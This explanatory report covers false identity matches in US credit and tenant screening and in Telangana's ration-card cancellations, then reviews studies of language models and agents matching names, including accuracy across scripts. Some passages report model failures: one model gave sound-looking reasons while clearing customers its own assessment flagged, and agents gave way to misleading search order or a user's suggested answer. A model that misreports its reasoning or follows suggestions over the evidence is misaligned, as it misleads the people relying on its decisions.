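The jury found that TransUnion had wilfully broken the law in its treatment of all 8,185 people. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that only 1,853 of them could seek damages in federal court over the inaccurate alerts. Both sides had agreed before the trial that, during the seven months, TransUnion had sent potential creditors the reports of these 1,853 people but not those of the other 6,332.

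The majority held that a person must have suffered a "concrete" harm, not just a violation of the law, to sue for damages. Telling a car dealer that a customer may be a terrorist resembles defamation, which courts have long treated as a harm. The majority compared an alert that nobody outside the company saw to a defamatory letter left in a desk drawer. People at serious and imminent risk of harm may ask a court to prevent it, but the risk alone does not entitle them to damages.

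Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the four dissenters, argued that TransUnion owed the duty of accuracy to each person individually, so breaching it was enough to let that person sue. The Ninth Circuit had earlier pointed out that credit reports exist to be sent to others. A lender could have requested any of the 6,332 files at a moment's notice. Mermin, Gentes and Pottenger (2021), in *Brief for UC Berkeley Center for Consumer Law and Economic Justice*, argued that TransUnion had probably sent out every class member's report at least twice between February 2010 and December 2013. Most of that period fell outside the seven months covered by the case.

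The ruling gives companies less reason to find wrong matches early, because a company that leaves a false match in someone's file faces no claim for damages in federal court until the match causes a concrete harm, such as a lender seeing it.

After the ruling, the two sides settled. In *Ramirez v. Trans Union, LLC* (2022), the US District Court for the Northern District of California approved a $9 million settlement fund, almost 12 years after Ramirez visited the dealership.

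| Stage | People entitled to payment | Amount per person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jury verdict | 8,185 | $7,337 | $60 million |
| After the Ninth Circuit's ruling | 8,185 | $4,921 | $40 million |
| Settlement | 1,939 | over $2,200 | $9 million, including legal costs |

Any of the 6,332 could still join the settlement by showing that a third party had received the alert during the seven months. Only 305 tried, and the administrator accepted 147 of their claims. The accepted claims suggest that TransUnion had sent out some reports missing from its records, and that the agreed figure of 1,853 was therefore too low. Another 420 claims came from people who were not on any class list.

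The payments were large for this kind of case. The court cited a survey of similar settlements that averaged about $35 per person. But about 98 percent of the people the Supreme Court had excluded received nothing.

### Other people's criminal records in tenant reports

Landlords often pay a screening company to check whether an applicant has a criminal record or a past eviction. RealPage, a Texas company, used software to match rental applications with criminal records. The software compiled reports and sent them to landlords online, according to the National Law Review's *FTC Settles Fair Credit Reporting Act Action*. A wrong match could therefore reach a landlord without anyone at RealPage looking at it.

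From January 2012 to September 2017, RealPage required last names to match exactly but accepted inexact first names, middle names and birth dates, according to Inman's *Tenant screener RealPage pays $3M for imprecise criminal records tool* (2018). The FTC (Federal Trade Commission), which enforces the accuracy duty, gives the example of an Anthony Jones born on 15 October 1967 who would match one born on 15 October 1968.

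Accepting a one-year difference in birth dates adds many false matches, and accepting similar first names adds more. Suppose the database holds criminal records for 1,000 other men called Anthony Jones, with birth dates spread evenly over 60 years. Matching on name and exact birth date would produce, on average, about one false match for every 22 applicants with that name. If the software also accepts the same day in the year before or after, the rate triples to about one for every seven.

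The FTC alleged that RealPage applied only limited filters to these matches and did not check them for accuracy, even for people with common names. As a result, it wrongly told landlords that some applicants had criminal records or were on sex-offender registries. RealPage paid $3 million in 2018, then the largest civil penalty the FTC had obtained from a background-screening company.

RealPage disputed the allegations and said it had settled to avoid the cost of litigation. It said the whole industry faced the underlying problem, because most courts leave Social Security and driver's licence numbers out of their public records. Those omissions do make matching harder, and clerks do mistype birth years, so an exact-match rule would miss some applicants' real convictions. But the remaining identifiers matter more when the strongest ones are missing, so a one-year difference in birth year is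 a reason to check the full court file before reporting a match to a landlord.

AppFolio, a California company, bought criminal and eviction records from an outside vendor for its tenant screening reports. The FTC alleged that until at least April 2019 AppFolio had no reasonable procedures for checking these records before adding them to the reports, and that it changed nothing when renters complained (Consumer Finance Monitor, *FTC settles claims alleging tenant background screening company failed to use reasonable*, 2020). AppFolio agreed to pay $4.25 million and to leave out evictions and non-conviction criminal records more than seven years old. Better matching would not keep these old records out of reports, because they may belong to the right applicant.

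Nobody appears to have counted the renters who lost a home because of either company's errors. The number who disputed their reports is a poor estimate, since an applicant whom a landlord turns down may look elsewhere instead of filing a dispute. The two settlements did less for the people affected than the TransUnion case did, because civil penalties go to the government and a renter who wanted compensation had to sue separately.

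### Is name-only matching still allowed?

In a November 2021 advisory opinion, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2021) concluded that a company breaks the accuracy duty if it attaches information to a person solely because the first and last names are identical or similar. According to Troutman Pepper's *CFPB Issues Advisory Opinion on Name-Only Matching* (2021), the bureau classed the opinion as an "interpretive rule", meaning its reading of existing law.

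The opinion clearly covered TransUnion's old alerts. It would not have settled the RealPage case, because RealPage also compared birth dates, though loosely. For the same reason, it would not settle a case about a rule like Crosscheck's.

The bureau withdrew the opinion on 12 May 2025, along with a 2024 opinion on background screening (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). They were among 67 guidance documents it withdrew that day, according to the NCLC (2025), a consumer law centre.

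The withdrawal did not make name-only matching legal. The statute still requires reasonable procedures, and the ruling in Cortez's case, issued 11 years before the opinion, still stands. The NCLC advises lawyers that they can still use the withdrawn documents in court. But companies can now more easily argue that the law is unclear. The industry's trade association had already pointed to a 2020 appeals ruling that a law firm described as permitting companies to report "unmatched" criminal records (CDIA, 2021).

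Enforcement has also weakened. The bureau has dismissed most of its enforcement actions since February 2025, according to Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*. The FTC can still bring cases and consumers can still sue, but the TransUnion ruling keeps many people with errors in their files from seeking damages in federal court.

### Telangana's cancelled food cards

In the Indian state of Telangana, poor families need a food security card to get subsidised food. The state government decides who is eligible using Samagra Vedika, a system the police first used to identify criminals. It combines records about each person from many sources, including data on assets such as cars (Amnesty International, 2024).

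An investigation published by the Rainforest Journalism Fund reports that a widow, identified as Bee, lost her family's card because of a wrong match. The system had mistaken her late husband, a rickshaw puller named Syed Ali, for Syed Hyder Ali, who owned a car.

The exact match rule does not appear to be public. Posidex, the company that runs the system for the state, did not answer The Reporters' Collective's questions for *A poor woman is declared rich, a living man dead*. In Bee's case, "Syed Ali" and "Syed Hyder Ali" have a similarity of only 0.57 by ordinary edit distance, so the software probably ignored the extra name or gave a lot of weight to other details, such as the address. The Siasat Daily's *Hyderabad cancelled ration cards from 2016 to be reverified* reports that S. Q. Masood, an activist in Hyderabad who took the state to court, believes the software merges people who share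 a name and live in the same area.

Officials could overrule the system, but they had to give reasons and evidence. Accepting its result took less work, and the authorities did so in Bee's case.

#### How many cards were cancelled?

The Rainforest Journalism Fund investigation found that Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million ration cards between 2014 and 2019 and rejected 142,086 new applications, all without notice. The Supreme Court of India (2022) refers to 1.9 million cancelled cards, and Deccan Herald's *Supreme Court questions Telangana over cancelling 21 lakh ration cards* reports 2.1 million.

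None of these figures is a count of wrong matches. Some of the families were ineligible. The state applied 17 criteria, and some cancellations in the 2014–2019 total may predate the system, which The South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024) links to deletions from 2016 onwards. The state government initially claimed that everyone it had excluded was a fraudulent claimant. Even if it had been right about 99 percent of the 1.86 million cards, about 18,600 families would have wrongly lost theirs.

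#### The court-ordered re-check

The state's High Court first rejected Masood's case, holding that it could not grant relief because the pandemic lockdown had ended. In April 2022, the Supreme Court of India called that order "cryptic" and told Telangana to verify every cancelled card in the field. Officials would have to check each family's circumstances in person instead of relying on the linked records.

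The re-check has not produced a complete public count of the wrongful cancellations. The Reporters' Collective published data on the re-check only up to July 2022, about three months after the court's order. According to The South First, the Collective's investigation put the number of people wrongly denied benefits in the thousands, but that is not an error rate for all 1.9 million cards.

Even a complete re-check could miss wrongful cancellations, because some families had lost their cards up to eight years earlier. If a family was poor in 2016 but had bought a car by 2022, an inspector could easily conclude that the cancellation had been right. Some people had presumably died or moved away. The re-check also needed to record why each wrongful cancellation had happened, because different errors needed different corrections. The state had to separate two men's records in Bee's case, for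 example, and update the vehicle register for a man who had sold his car.

Bee and at least four other women petitioned the High Court themselves. In November 2023, the court found two of the petitioners eligible for food, but they had to wait for the state to issue new cards. In January 2024, Telangana invited applications for new cards and used the same system to assess them, The South First reported.

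### Were some groups harmed more than others?

None of the four cases (TransUnion, the two on tenant screening, and Telangana) measured a difference in error rates between groups, and the evidence for such a difference is indirect.

The case for expecting unequal error rates is strongest for TransUnion. In their brief, Mermin and colleagues cite census figures showing that 16.3 percent of Hispanic Americans have one of the group's ten most common surnames, and conclude that name-only matching puts Hispanic Americans at greater risk of false matches. As the North Carolina simulation showed, shared surnames do not always produce more false matches. But Mermin and colleagues also argue that Hispanic surnames dominate the sanctions list, and that nearly a quarter of the people on it come from Mexico, Venezuela or Colombia. This is a better reason to expect more false alerts for Hispanic Americans,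 because only people who share a name with somebody on the list can receive one.

The size of the gap is unknown. Researchers could estimate it from the surnames of the 8,185 class members, much as Huber and colleagues estimated the race of Wisconsin voters, if they also had the surnames of everyone TransUnion screened in the same period.

Rohit Chopra, then director of the consumer bureau, wrote in a statement published with the bureau's opinion that the risk of a name-only mismatch in tenant screening was "likely to be greater" for Hispanic, Black and Asian people (CFPB 2021). That too is an inference from surnames. Black Americans are also overrepresented in criminal records, so people who share their names may face more false matches, as with Florida's felon lists. In Telangana, the best-known victim's family has a Muslim name, but a few cases are not enough to establish whether Muslims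 suffered more errors than Hindus.

### Has an AI agent caused a case like these?

As of December 2026, no well-documented case in credit, housing or welfare involves a wrong match made by an AI agent or a language model. TransUnion and RealPage used conventional matching software, and the reporting on Samagra Vedika describes an algorithm for linking records, not a language model. The most prominent new dispute over matching in 2025 and 2026, over the expansion of SAVE, concerns database searches.

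This is weak evidence that such errors have not happened. A renter who loses a flat may be told only that they were refused, and the tenant report may not show whether a fixed rule or a language model attached the criminal record. Even in the TransUnion case, the details of the matching rule became public only because people sued.

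## Do language models match names more accurately, and for whom?

The software behind Crosscheck, TransUnion's alerts and RealPage's tenant reports compared names by their spelling. A language model can also use what its training text contains about names. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (Dasanaike, 2026) gives two examples that spelling alone gets wrong. "Robert" and "Roberta" have a string similarity of 0.97 but are almost certainly two people, while "Robert" and "Bob" have a similarity of only 0.50 but may well be the same man. Recent tests show that language models are more accurate than older software on average, but provide much less evidence about how evenly the improvement is spread.

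### Average accuracy on sanctions lists

The largest public test uses lists of sanctioned people, politicians and companies. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) contains 755,540 labelled pairs of records from 293 sources. Most of the labels come from analysts at OpenSanctions, which combines public watchlists into one database. The analysts compared two records at a time and decided whether both described the same person or thing.

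Smith and colleagues report their results mainly as F1 scores. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of true matches that a program finds (one minus the missed match rate):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

OpenSanctions' rule-based program reached 91.3 percent, and GPT-4o, the best language model, reached 99.0 percent. The false match rates in the table are approximate because they were calculated from rounded error counts.

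| Method | F1 | Precision | Missed match rate | False match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering "same" every time | 87.0% | 76.9% | 0% | 100% |
| Rule-based program | 91.3% | 84.5% | 0.6% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.5% | 99.1% | 8.0% | 3% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 98.5% | 98.4% | 1.3% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 99.0% | 98.8% | 0.9% | 4% |

F1 gives equal weight to precision and recall, which can hide differences that matter to the people affected. Claude Opus 4.5 has a lower F1 than GPT-4o because it missed 8 percent of the true matches, but it made fewer false matches. It would therefore be safer than GPT-4o for a voter purge but worse for finding a patient's old records.

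In one error, the rule-based program gave a score of 0.98 out of 1 to a pair of different men called Khalid Mehmood, both on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons. One has an address in Lahore and the other in Attock, and they have different fathers' names and national identity numbers. A clerk could tell them apart by their identity numbers, but the program gave more weight to the shared name, country and list than to these differences.

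The language models did better at detecting such conflicts, partly because the prompt instructed them to look for contradictions. It also instructed them to answer "same" unless they found proof of a difference. That default suits a test in which most pairs match, but it would be dangerous in a search that returns many people with the same name. If the two records had contained only a name and a country, they would not have conflicted, and a model following the prompt would have merged them. Half of the records in the dataset have five or fewer fields filled in.

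The scores are also higher than a bank should expect from checking its customers. The two records belong together in 76.9 percent of the pairs, so answering "same" every time produces an F1 of 87 percent. Analysts judged only two thirds of the pairs. When an analyst merges two records of a politician, the system automatically merges the attached records of the offices that politician held, and the dataset counts each of these as another true match.

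The automatic merges inflate some methods' scores more than others, although Smith and colleagues argue that the effect is uniform. If each method got all the automatic pairs right, leaving them out would lower GPT-4o's F1 by less than one point, to about 98.2 percent, and the rule-based program's by almost six points, to about 85.6 percent. The language model's advantage on the pairs that needed a judgment is therefore probably larger than in the headline figures.

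An average this high can still hide a serious problem for a small group. Only 3.8 percent of the pairs compare a name in Latin letters with one in another script. Smith and colleagues found that the language models' errors were concentrated in these pairs and in pairs with small data-entry differences, such as birth dates one day apart. A model that got 40 percent of the cross-script pairs wrong and everything else right would be 98.5 percent accurate, slightly better than GPT-4o. Also, only 38 percent of the pairs compare two people, and most of the rest compare companies or political offices.

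Other high averages come from narrower tests. In *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, Allen and Hatfield (2025) of the US Federal Reserve found that language models produced 92 percent fewer false alerts than the best conventional method and detected 11 percent more true matches. They tested organisation names and street addresses from ten countries whose main languages are English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. They left out personal names because the US sanctions list contains so many transliterated ones. The most common languages on that list include Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi.

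*Structure-Guided Entity Resolution* (Chourasia, 2026) reports 99.02 percent accuracy on 50,000 real pairs for a name matcher that the fantasy sports platform Dream11 uses. The matcher's F1 of 0.994 implies that about four in five of those pairs were true matches, so this test also provides little evidence of how it would perform with many namesakes.

### The same people in another script

In *Same Entity, Different Script*, Gopal, Pravin and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's answers change when only the script of people's names changes. They took 601 people from the online database Wikidata and paired each one's usual name with an alias, birth name, pseudonym or nickname. All the names have established forms in both Latin letters and Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi. For comparison, they also paired each person with someone else, nearly always of the same occupation,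 such as Lady Gaga with Reese Witherspoon.

The team asked each model, in three different wordings, whether the two names belonged to the same person. They also swapped the answer letters so that a model that always chose "A" would not appear accurate.

When the question was in Marathi, the small model Qwen2.5-7B recognised 35.1 percent of same-person pairs in Latin letters but only 8.5 percent in Devanagari. It correctly rejected more than 99 percent of different-person pairs in both scripts. In a repeat of the test with 374 of the people and their names in Malayalam, a script from southern India, the model recognised only 5.3 percent of same-person pairs, compared with 48.8 percent in Latin letters.

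The gap between scripts is more informative than the individual figures, which do not predict how often a matching agent would fail. The people and the question were the same in each script. Even the results for Latin letters are poor, because the model had no birth dates or addresses and a pseudonym may share no letters with the person's real name.

#### A threshold in the wrong place

Much of the gap comes from the threshold for accepting a match. Gopal and colleagues scored each pair by subtracting the model's preference for "no" from its preference for "yes", and the model accepts a pair when the score is above zero. In Malayalam, a randomly chosen same-person pair had a 92.5 percent chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen different-person pair. The model ranked the pairs well but rejected nearly all of them because their scores were negative.

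Adding the same constant to every score has the same effect as lowering the threshold. Gopal and colleagues chose a constant using 120 people and tested it on another 120, with the names in Devanagari and the question in Marathi.

| | Without the constant | With the constant |
|---|---|---|
| Same-person pairs recognised | 5.8% | 80.8% |
| Different-person pairs wrongly matched | 0.8% | 5.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.525 | 0.879 |

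Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of same-person pairs and the share of different-person pairs that the model gets right. It rose sharply, but the false match rate also rose about sixfold. An election office comparing 10,000 pairs of different people would get about 500 false matches instead of 80. The office could calibrate by group, using a separate constant for each script, but it would face the same trade-off within each script.

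A simple classifier using five measures of name similarity did better on this test than the language model, with a balanced accuracy of 0.933, because the pairs of different people usually had quite different names. The model's scores still separated the pairs about as well when the team chose pairs of different people whose names were as similar as those in the true pairs, but the team found close enough names for only 144 of the 601 people. The test did not include namesakes such as the two David Johnsons, so the constant might work less well for them.

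Automatically converting names to Latin letters did not reliably help either. Gopal and colleagues tried five conversion schemes, which reproduced the established Latin spelling of no more than 4.5 percent of the names. Substituting the established spellings raised the results to the level seen with Latin script. An agent therefore needs the familiar spelling, and may gain nothing by romanising an unfamiliar name by rule.

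Making a model more accurate does not necessarily make its error rates more equal, either. When the team adjusted Qwen's internal activity to favour "yes", the share of Devanagari pairs it recognised in the test group rose from 6.5 to 33.5 percent. The share for Latin letters rose from 34.0 to 62.9 percent, so the gap grew by about two percentage points.

#### Other models, different mistakes

The table shows results for the five models when the question was in English. Asking in English raised Qwen's recognition rates in both scripts. Sarvam-M is a model adapted to Indian languages.

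| Model | Same person recognised, Devanagari | Same person recognised, Latin | Different people matched, Devanagari | Different people matched, Latin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.2% | 56.3% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 27.7% | 68.1% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.9% | 67.8% | 14.7% | 6.3% |
| Sarvam-M 24B | 82.7% | 87.6% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Gemma-2-2b | 97.3% | 98.1% | 78.3% | 58.5% |

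All five models recognised fewer matches in Devanagari, but the more common kind of error depended on the model. If an office used Qwen or Mistral, most errors for people with names in Devanagari would be missed matches. Gemma would mostly give them false matches, and more of these than it would give people with names in Latin letters.

Sarvam-M had the smallest gap of the models that did not accept most pairs. This suggests that training on Indian languages helps, but the evidence is limited because Sarvam-M and the Mistral model in the table came from different versions of Mistral-Small.

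All five models are small, with 2 billion to 24 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and none is a 2026 frontier model. Small models still matter here because banks and government offices that cannot send personal data to an outside company often want a model they can run themselves.

### Clearing sanctions alerts

In *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, Huyut (2026) tested language models on a job that a bank might give them. Screening customers against a sanctions list produces many false alerts. A junior analyst clears the alerts that plainly concern someone else and escalates the rest to an investigator. Huyut, who works at a Turkish bank, registered the hypotheses and planned tests before running the models on the study data, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis after seeing the results.

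Huyut created 12,200 synthetic customers using the UK and EU sanctions lists. Of these, 1,200 were listed people whose names were written as a Turkish bank might record them, and 11,000 were innocent customers, including namesakes with different birth dates and people with similar surnames. A conventional filter compared the customers with the lists and raised alerts.

Three open models then applied a written policy to each alert. The policy allowed them to clear a customer only if the birth date conflicted with every date on the list entry or the name was truly different. Small date errors, such as a swapped day and month, did not count as conflicts, and variant spellings did not count as different names. For comparison, Huyut ran a simple rule that cleared an alert only when the dates conflicted.

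| Method | Listed people cleared by mistake, as first counted (of 1,117) | After removing faulty test records (of 1,097) | Innocent customers escalated, per 1,000 screened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date rule | 20 | 0 | 24.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21 | 21 | 16.9 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 25 | 24 | 7.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 17 | 17 | 0.6 |

Using the models spared many innocent customers an investigation. Of the 1,653 innocent customers with alerts, Gemma escalated seven and the date rule escalated 298. The models helped most with customers who shared a listed person's birth date but had a different surname. The date rule cannot clear these customers because it does not compare names.

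Huyut's safety test compared how often the models and the rule missed listed people. A model passed if the results ruled out a miss rate more than two percentage points above the rule's. All three models passed, but only because of a mistake in the test data.

The rule missed 20 listed people because of an error in the program that made small changes to their birth dates. Huyut had not meant to give any listed person a conflicting date, so the rule should not have missed anyone. When changing one digit of the day produced an impossible or very late day, the program used the 18th instead. A person born on the 30th could therefore get a date that conflicted with the list. The rule correctly cleared these customers under the policy, but the test counted them as misses. The models wrongly escalated them in 59 of 60 decisions, which the test counted as successes.

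Once Huyut removed the faulty records, the rule missed nobody and all three models failed the safety test. Huyut did this analysis after seeing the results and did not rerun the models on corrected dates, but the conclusion is convincing because the fault is easy to trace.

The models tended to make different mistakes. DeepSeek treated small date differences as conflicts in 18 of its 21 misses, a mistake Smith and colleagues also found in other models. Gemma treated variants of a name as different names in 11 of its 17 misses, mostly when the words were reordered or contained typos. Qwen marked both the name and the date as compatible with the list but still cleared the customer in 17 of its 24 misses. Someone who read only Qwen's reasons would have found nothing wrong with them. Huyut recommends using a fixed program to check dates and having people review a sample of the alerts that a model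 clears.

These weaknesses could affect some groups more than others. DeepSeek's would matter most for people whose birth date varies slightly between records, and Gemma's for people such as Baofang Jin, whose surname comes first in some records and last in others. But Huyut does not break down the models' errors by name origin, so the size of any such gap is unknown.

Huyut tested moderate-sized models with their reasoning mode switched off, so stronger models might miss fewer people. The customers were also synthetic, and real names and typing errors may be harder or easier to judge.

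### Names that never reach the model

The largest losses in Huyut's test happened before the models received any records. The filter raised an alert when a customer's name was at least 85 percent similar to a name on the list.

| How the listed person's name appeared | Found by spelling similarity | Found with embeddings added |
|---|---|---|
| Exact name, alias or changed word order | 100% | 100% |
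| Typing errors | 99% | 99.5% |
| Turkish romanisation of a Cyrillic name | 90.5% | 96% |
| Turkish spelling of an Arabic name | 69% | 74% |

The filter missed 83 of the 1,200 listed people, and 62 of those 83 had Arabic names in Turkish spelling, such as "Abdurrahman" for a man listed as "Abd al-Rahman". No model in the later step cleared more than 25 listed people by mistake.

Embeddings, the numbers a language model produces to represent a text, let a program find related names even when their letters differ. With embeddings added, the filter found 22 more listed people but also raised 1,560 more alerts, about 71 for each extra person. Embeddings closed more of the gap for Cyrillic names than for Arabic ones, probably because the list often includes the original Cyrillic spelling.

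This kind of loss is easy to overlook because most tests start with pairs that have already passed a filter. *Evaluating Blocking Biases in Entity Matching* (2024) points to this gap in fairness research and warns that a biased filter can exclude members of some groups before matching begins.

Dasanaike's own program, EnsembleLink, collects up to 60 candidates for each record by comparing embeddings and short runs of letters, then ranks them with a combination of language models and spelling measures. Its advantage over older programs depends almost entirely on which names it matches. For North Carolina voters who had changed address, it reached an F1 of 97.5 percent using names and birth years, compared with 97.4 percent for Splink. It linked the names of people, organisations and places in Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Russian and Spanish to their English forms with an F1 of 75.9 percent,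 compared with 3.7 percent for Splink.

But EnsembleLink also links names that have no match. Dasanaike removed the correct answer for a fifth of the records and counted how often each program linked those records to something else. Of these records, EnsembleLink wrongly linked 6.5 percent of the North Carolina voters and 33.6 percent of the foreign-language names. The comparison is not quite fair, because the voters' records included a birth year and the foreign-language names had no other details. Still, most people a bank checks against a watchlist are not on it, so this is the error that would harm them. A program that finds many more matches across scripts could also make most of its false matches against innocent people with foreign names.

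### Do newer models close the gap?

No published study appears to have used realistic personal records to compare how often the strongest models of 2026 make false and missed matches for names of different origins. In the closest study, *When Names Cross Scripts*, Chen and Zhang (2026) tested models on historical names from the Mongol Empire and its neighbours, which appear in sources in many languages and scripts. They gave the models pairs of names and let them answer "same", "different" or "ambiguous".

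Given only the names, the four commercial models (Gemini 3.7 Flash and three versions of GPT-5.6) answered "ambiguous" for 64 to 96 percent of 316 pairs, and at least 96.5 percent of their other answers were right. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, never answered "ambiguous" and was wrong about a third of the time.

Chen and Zhang then added short descriptions from historical sources to 108 of the pairs, with details such as a person's relatives, office and period. The commercial models got at least 99 percent of these pairs right, and Qwen got 88 percent. Qwen did better, at 94 percent, when given only the descriptions. Adding the names made it wrongly merge ten pairs of different people whom it had previously told apart.

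Five pairs were namesakes, such as two people recorded as Oghul Qaimish. None of the models got any of them right from the names alone. With the descriptions, the five models got 24 of the 25 answers right and called the other ambiguous.

This suggests that newer models can overcome differences in script when they have good evidence about both people. But the test was small, and Chen and Zhang included a pair only if they had suitable evidence for both records. Voter files don't describe a person's relatives or career. The models' "ambiguous" answers are useful if they send cases to a person, but they could also mean longer waits for people whose names produce those answers, which the test did not measure.

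OpenSanctions uses language models to find duplicates in its own database. According to its *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026), one model proposes a decision on a pair of records and another checks for reasons to reject it. If their outputs differ, a person reviews the pair. In one case, two records of a Chinese politician agreed on name, birth month and ethnicity, but the second model flagged that one placed him in Ningxia's delegation to the national legislature and the other in Gansu's. The models also make odd mistakes, such as treating it as doubtful that a defence minister could later become prime minister.

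OpenSanctions does not give error rates for this system. It credits the successes to biographies and other descriptive text. Far more of this text exists about politicians than about ordinary tenants or benefit claimants.

### Model, threshold or filter?

An office that misses more matches for some groups than for others can trace the cause by checking where the correct pairs were lost. If the filter removed a pair before it reached the model, neither a better model nor a new threshold will recover it. Most of the missed Arabic names in Huyut's test were lost this way. If the model scored the correct pairs above the wrong ones but still rejected them, the threshold is the main problem. This explains much of Qwen2.5's trouble with Devanagari and Malayalam.

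The remaining errors come from the models. After accounting for a model's general tendency to answer "yes" or "no", Gopal and colleagues found that Qwen and Gemma distinguished people better when the names were in Latin letters, as did Llama when the question was in English. Moving a single threshold cannot remove that difference. DeepSeek's date errors and Qwen3.8's tendency to contradict its own assessment are also faults in the models.

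A system with none of these gaps could still be wrong more often about some groups, because people in those groups have more namesakes. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (2025) describes an attempt to match American graduates with people who had published scientific papers. For people with East Asian names, only about 6 percent of the candidates with a similar name were the right person. The share was much higher for western European names.

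Suppose a model accepts 99 percent of true matches and 4 percent of false ones in every group, which is roughly how GPT-4o performed on the sanctions data. Out of 1,000 candidates with East Asian names, it would accept about 59 of the 60 true matches and 38 of the 940 false ones, so 39 percent of the matches it accepted would be wrong. In a group where half the candidates were true matches, only about 4 percent of the matches it accepted would be wrong.

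## What changes when an agent gathers the evidence and acts on the match?

In most record-matching tests, a language model receives two records and judges whether they belong to the same person. A matching agent has to find the second record itself, and its conclusion can lead directly to an adverse action.

In an invented example, a landlord in Columbus, Ohio, asks an agent whether Marcus Williams, a 38-year-old bus driver, has a criminal record that would rule him out as a tenant. The bus driver has no record, but in 2015 a Columbus court convicted another Marcus Williams, nine years older, of burglary. The table shows the steps at which the other man's record could affect the agent's work, and the kinds of data researchers have used to test each step.

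| Step | How the wrong man gets in | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Search | The agent adds "conviction" to the name, so pages about the convicted man come first | Invented facts |
| Choose what to read | It opens two news reports and skips the court file, which gives a birth date | Invented facts |
| Match | It accepts a shared name and city as enough | Sanctions lists and other name data |
| Merge | It links the application to a news report, and the report to the court file | Restaurants, music and other records, with conventional programs |
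| Summarise | It writes that a 38-year-old bus driver has a burglary conviction | Shopping and customer service |
| Recommend | It files "decline" without stating how likely the match is | Bank screening, without a test for namesakes |
| Store | It saves the profile, and another agent uses it next year | Company records |

A model that compares names more accurately would help with the match itself, but not with most of the other steps.

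### Deciding what to look up and when to stop

Papadakis, Korovesis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic ER*, propose treating record linkage as a series of decisions. Their agent plans what to do next, acts, observes the result and updates its belief about whether the records match, then repeats the cycle until it can decide. An action might be a cheap comparison of names, a costlier one by a language model, a web search or a question to a person. The agent chooses actions to maximise the expected value of

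accuracy − a × cost − b × delay

where a and b set how much accuracy is worth giving up to save money and time. For Marcus Williams, the agent might find the name comparison inconclusive and then decide whether the court file is worth the fee.

This formula gives a wrongful refusal and an overlooked conviction the same weight unless its designers weight them differently. A fixed limit on searches could also affect people unequally, since three searches may be enough to identify a man with a rare name but not enough to identify Marcus Williams.

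The proposal by Papadakis and colleagues contains no experiments, but it suggests tests in which the agent must combine several pieces of evidence, find facts missing from the original records, and revise its matches as new records arrive. Besides precision, recall and F1, the tests would measure cost, delay, the number of actions, how much the agent's questions burden people, and how much evidence it needs. None of these measures compares error rates between groups.

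Current agents are poor at deciding when to ask a person. In *When Search Agents Should Ask*, Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave models 211 research questions with vague or false clues, and a simulated user who could clarify them. The best model answered 43.1 percent correctly. Agents that kept searching instead of asking often did worse than agents that guessed. A prompt to watch for ambiguity raised average accuracy across ten models from 28.6 to 33.7 percent. The questions were mostly in Chinese and covered subjects such as films and games, so the scores don't predict how agents would handle tenants.

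A simpler safeguard is to check whether people share a name before gathering evidence. *mimeo* (2026) describes a program that compiles experts' public work for AI agents to use. The program first runs one web search to see whether several notable people share the expert's name. If so, it asks the user to choose one, or stops if no user is available.

### More searching can bring more false confirmation

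Suppose 2,000 other men are named Marcus Williams, and one in 50 has a conviction that a web search can find. The search could then find about 40 convicted namesakes whether or not the applicant has a record, so finding a conviction under his name gives the landlord almost no evidence that he has one. If only two other men shared his name, a search on an applicant without a record would find a convicted namesake about 4 percent of the time. Finding a conviction would then multiply the odds that the applicant has a record by about 25.

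Reading more sources doesn't necessarily help an agent identify someone. Five articles about one burglary all concern the same man, so they add no evidence about whether he is the applicant. An agent can also keep checking details until one fits. If it checks five details, each with a 10 percent chance of agreeing by coincidence, at least one will agree 41 percent of the time. A linkage program would subtract points for the details that disagree, but an agent may leave them out of its summary.

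Experiments have also found that the order of search results can mislead agents. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) tested ten models on small collections of invented documents. The first page of search results always included one document supporting the right answer and one supporting a wrong answer, and only their order changed. When the document supporting the wrong answer came first, nine of the ten models adopted that answer more often, by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. The tenth model gave too few usable responses to judge. When the models received all the evidence in full at the start, order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten.

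Opening the right document protected some models but not others. When the wrong document came first, Claude Opus 5 adopted the wrong answer in none of the 58 runs where it opened the right document and in 43 percent of the 142 runs where it didn't. GPT-5.6 Sol opened the right document in 193 of 200 runs and still adopted the wrong answer in 69 percent of them.

Accuracy can also fall when the user suggests a wrong answer. In Xiao and Yu's tests, it fell by 15 to 44 points in six of the nine models they could assess, and hardly changed in the other three. The two GPT-5.6 models found much less of the evidence against the suggestion. A landlord who asks an agent to "confirm the burglary conviction" could have the same effect. The documents in these tests were only about 18 words long, and some were written to mislead the agents, so error rates in real use could be very different.

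The published system most similar to the landlord's agent is one that screens bank customers for news of crime or corruption. *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank, 2026) describes an agent that searches the web for information about a customer and retrieves the top ten results. For each document, a language model scores three things from 0 to 1: its confidence that the document describes a person with the customer's name, how negative the description is, and how risky the person's activity is. The agent averages these scores across documents, and the model uses the results to produce a final risk score.

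The first question checks only whether the name matches, not whether it's the same person, so a report about the convicted Marcus Williams should get full marks. A bank can add a birth date or employer to the search, but the default question doesn't cover whether those details match the document.

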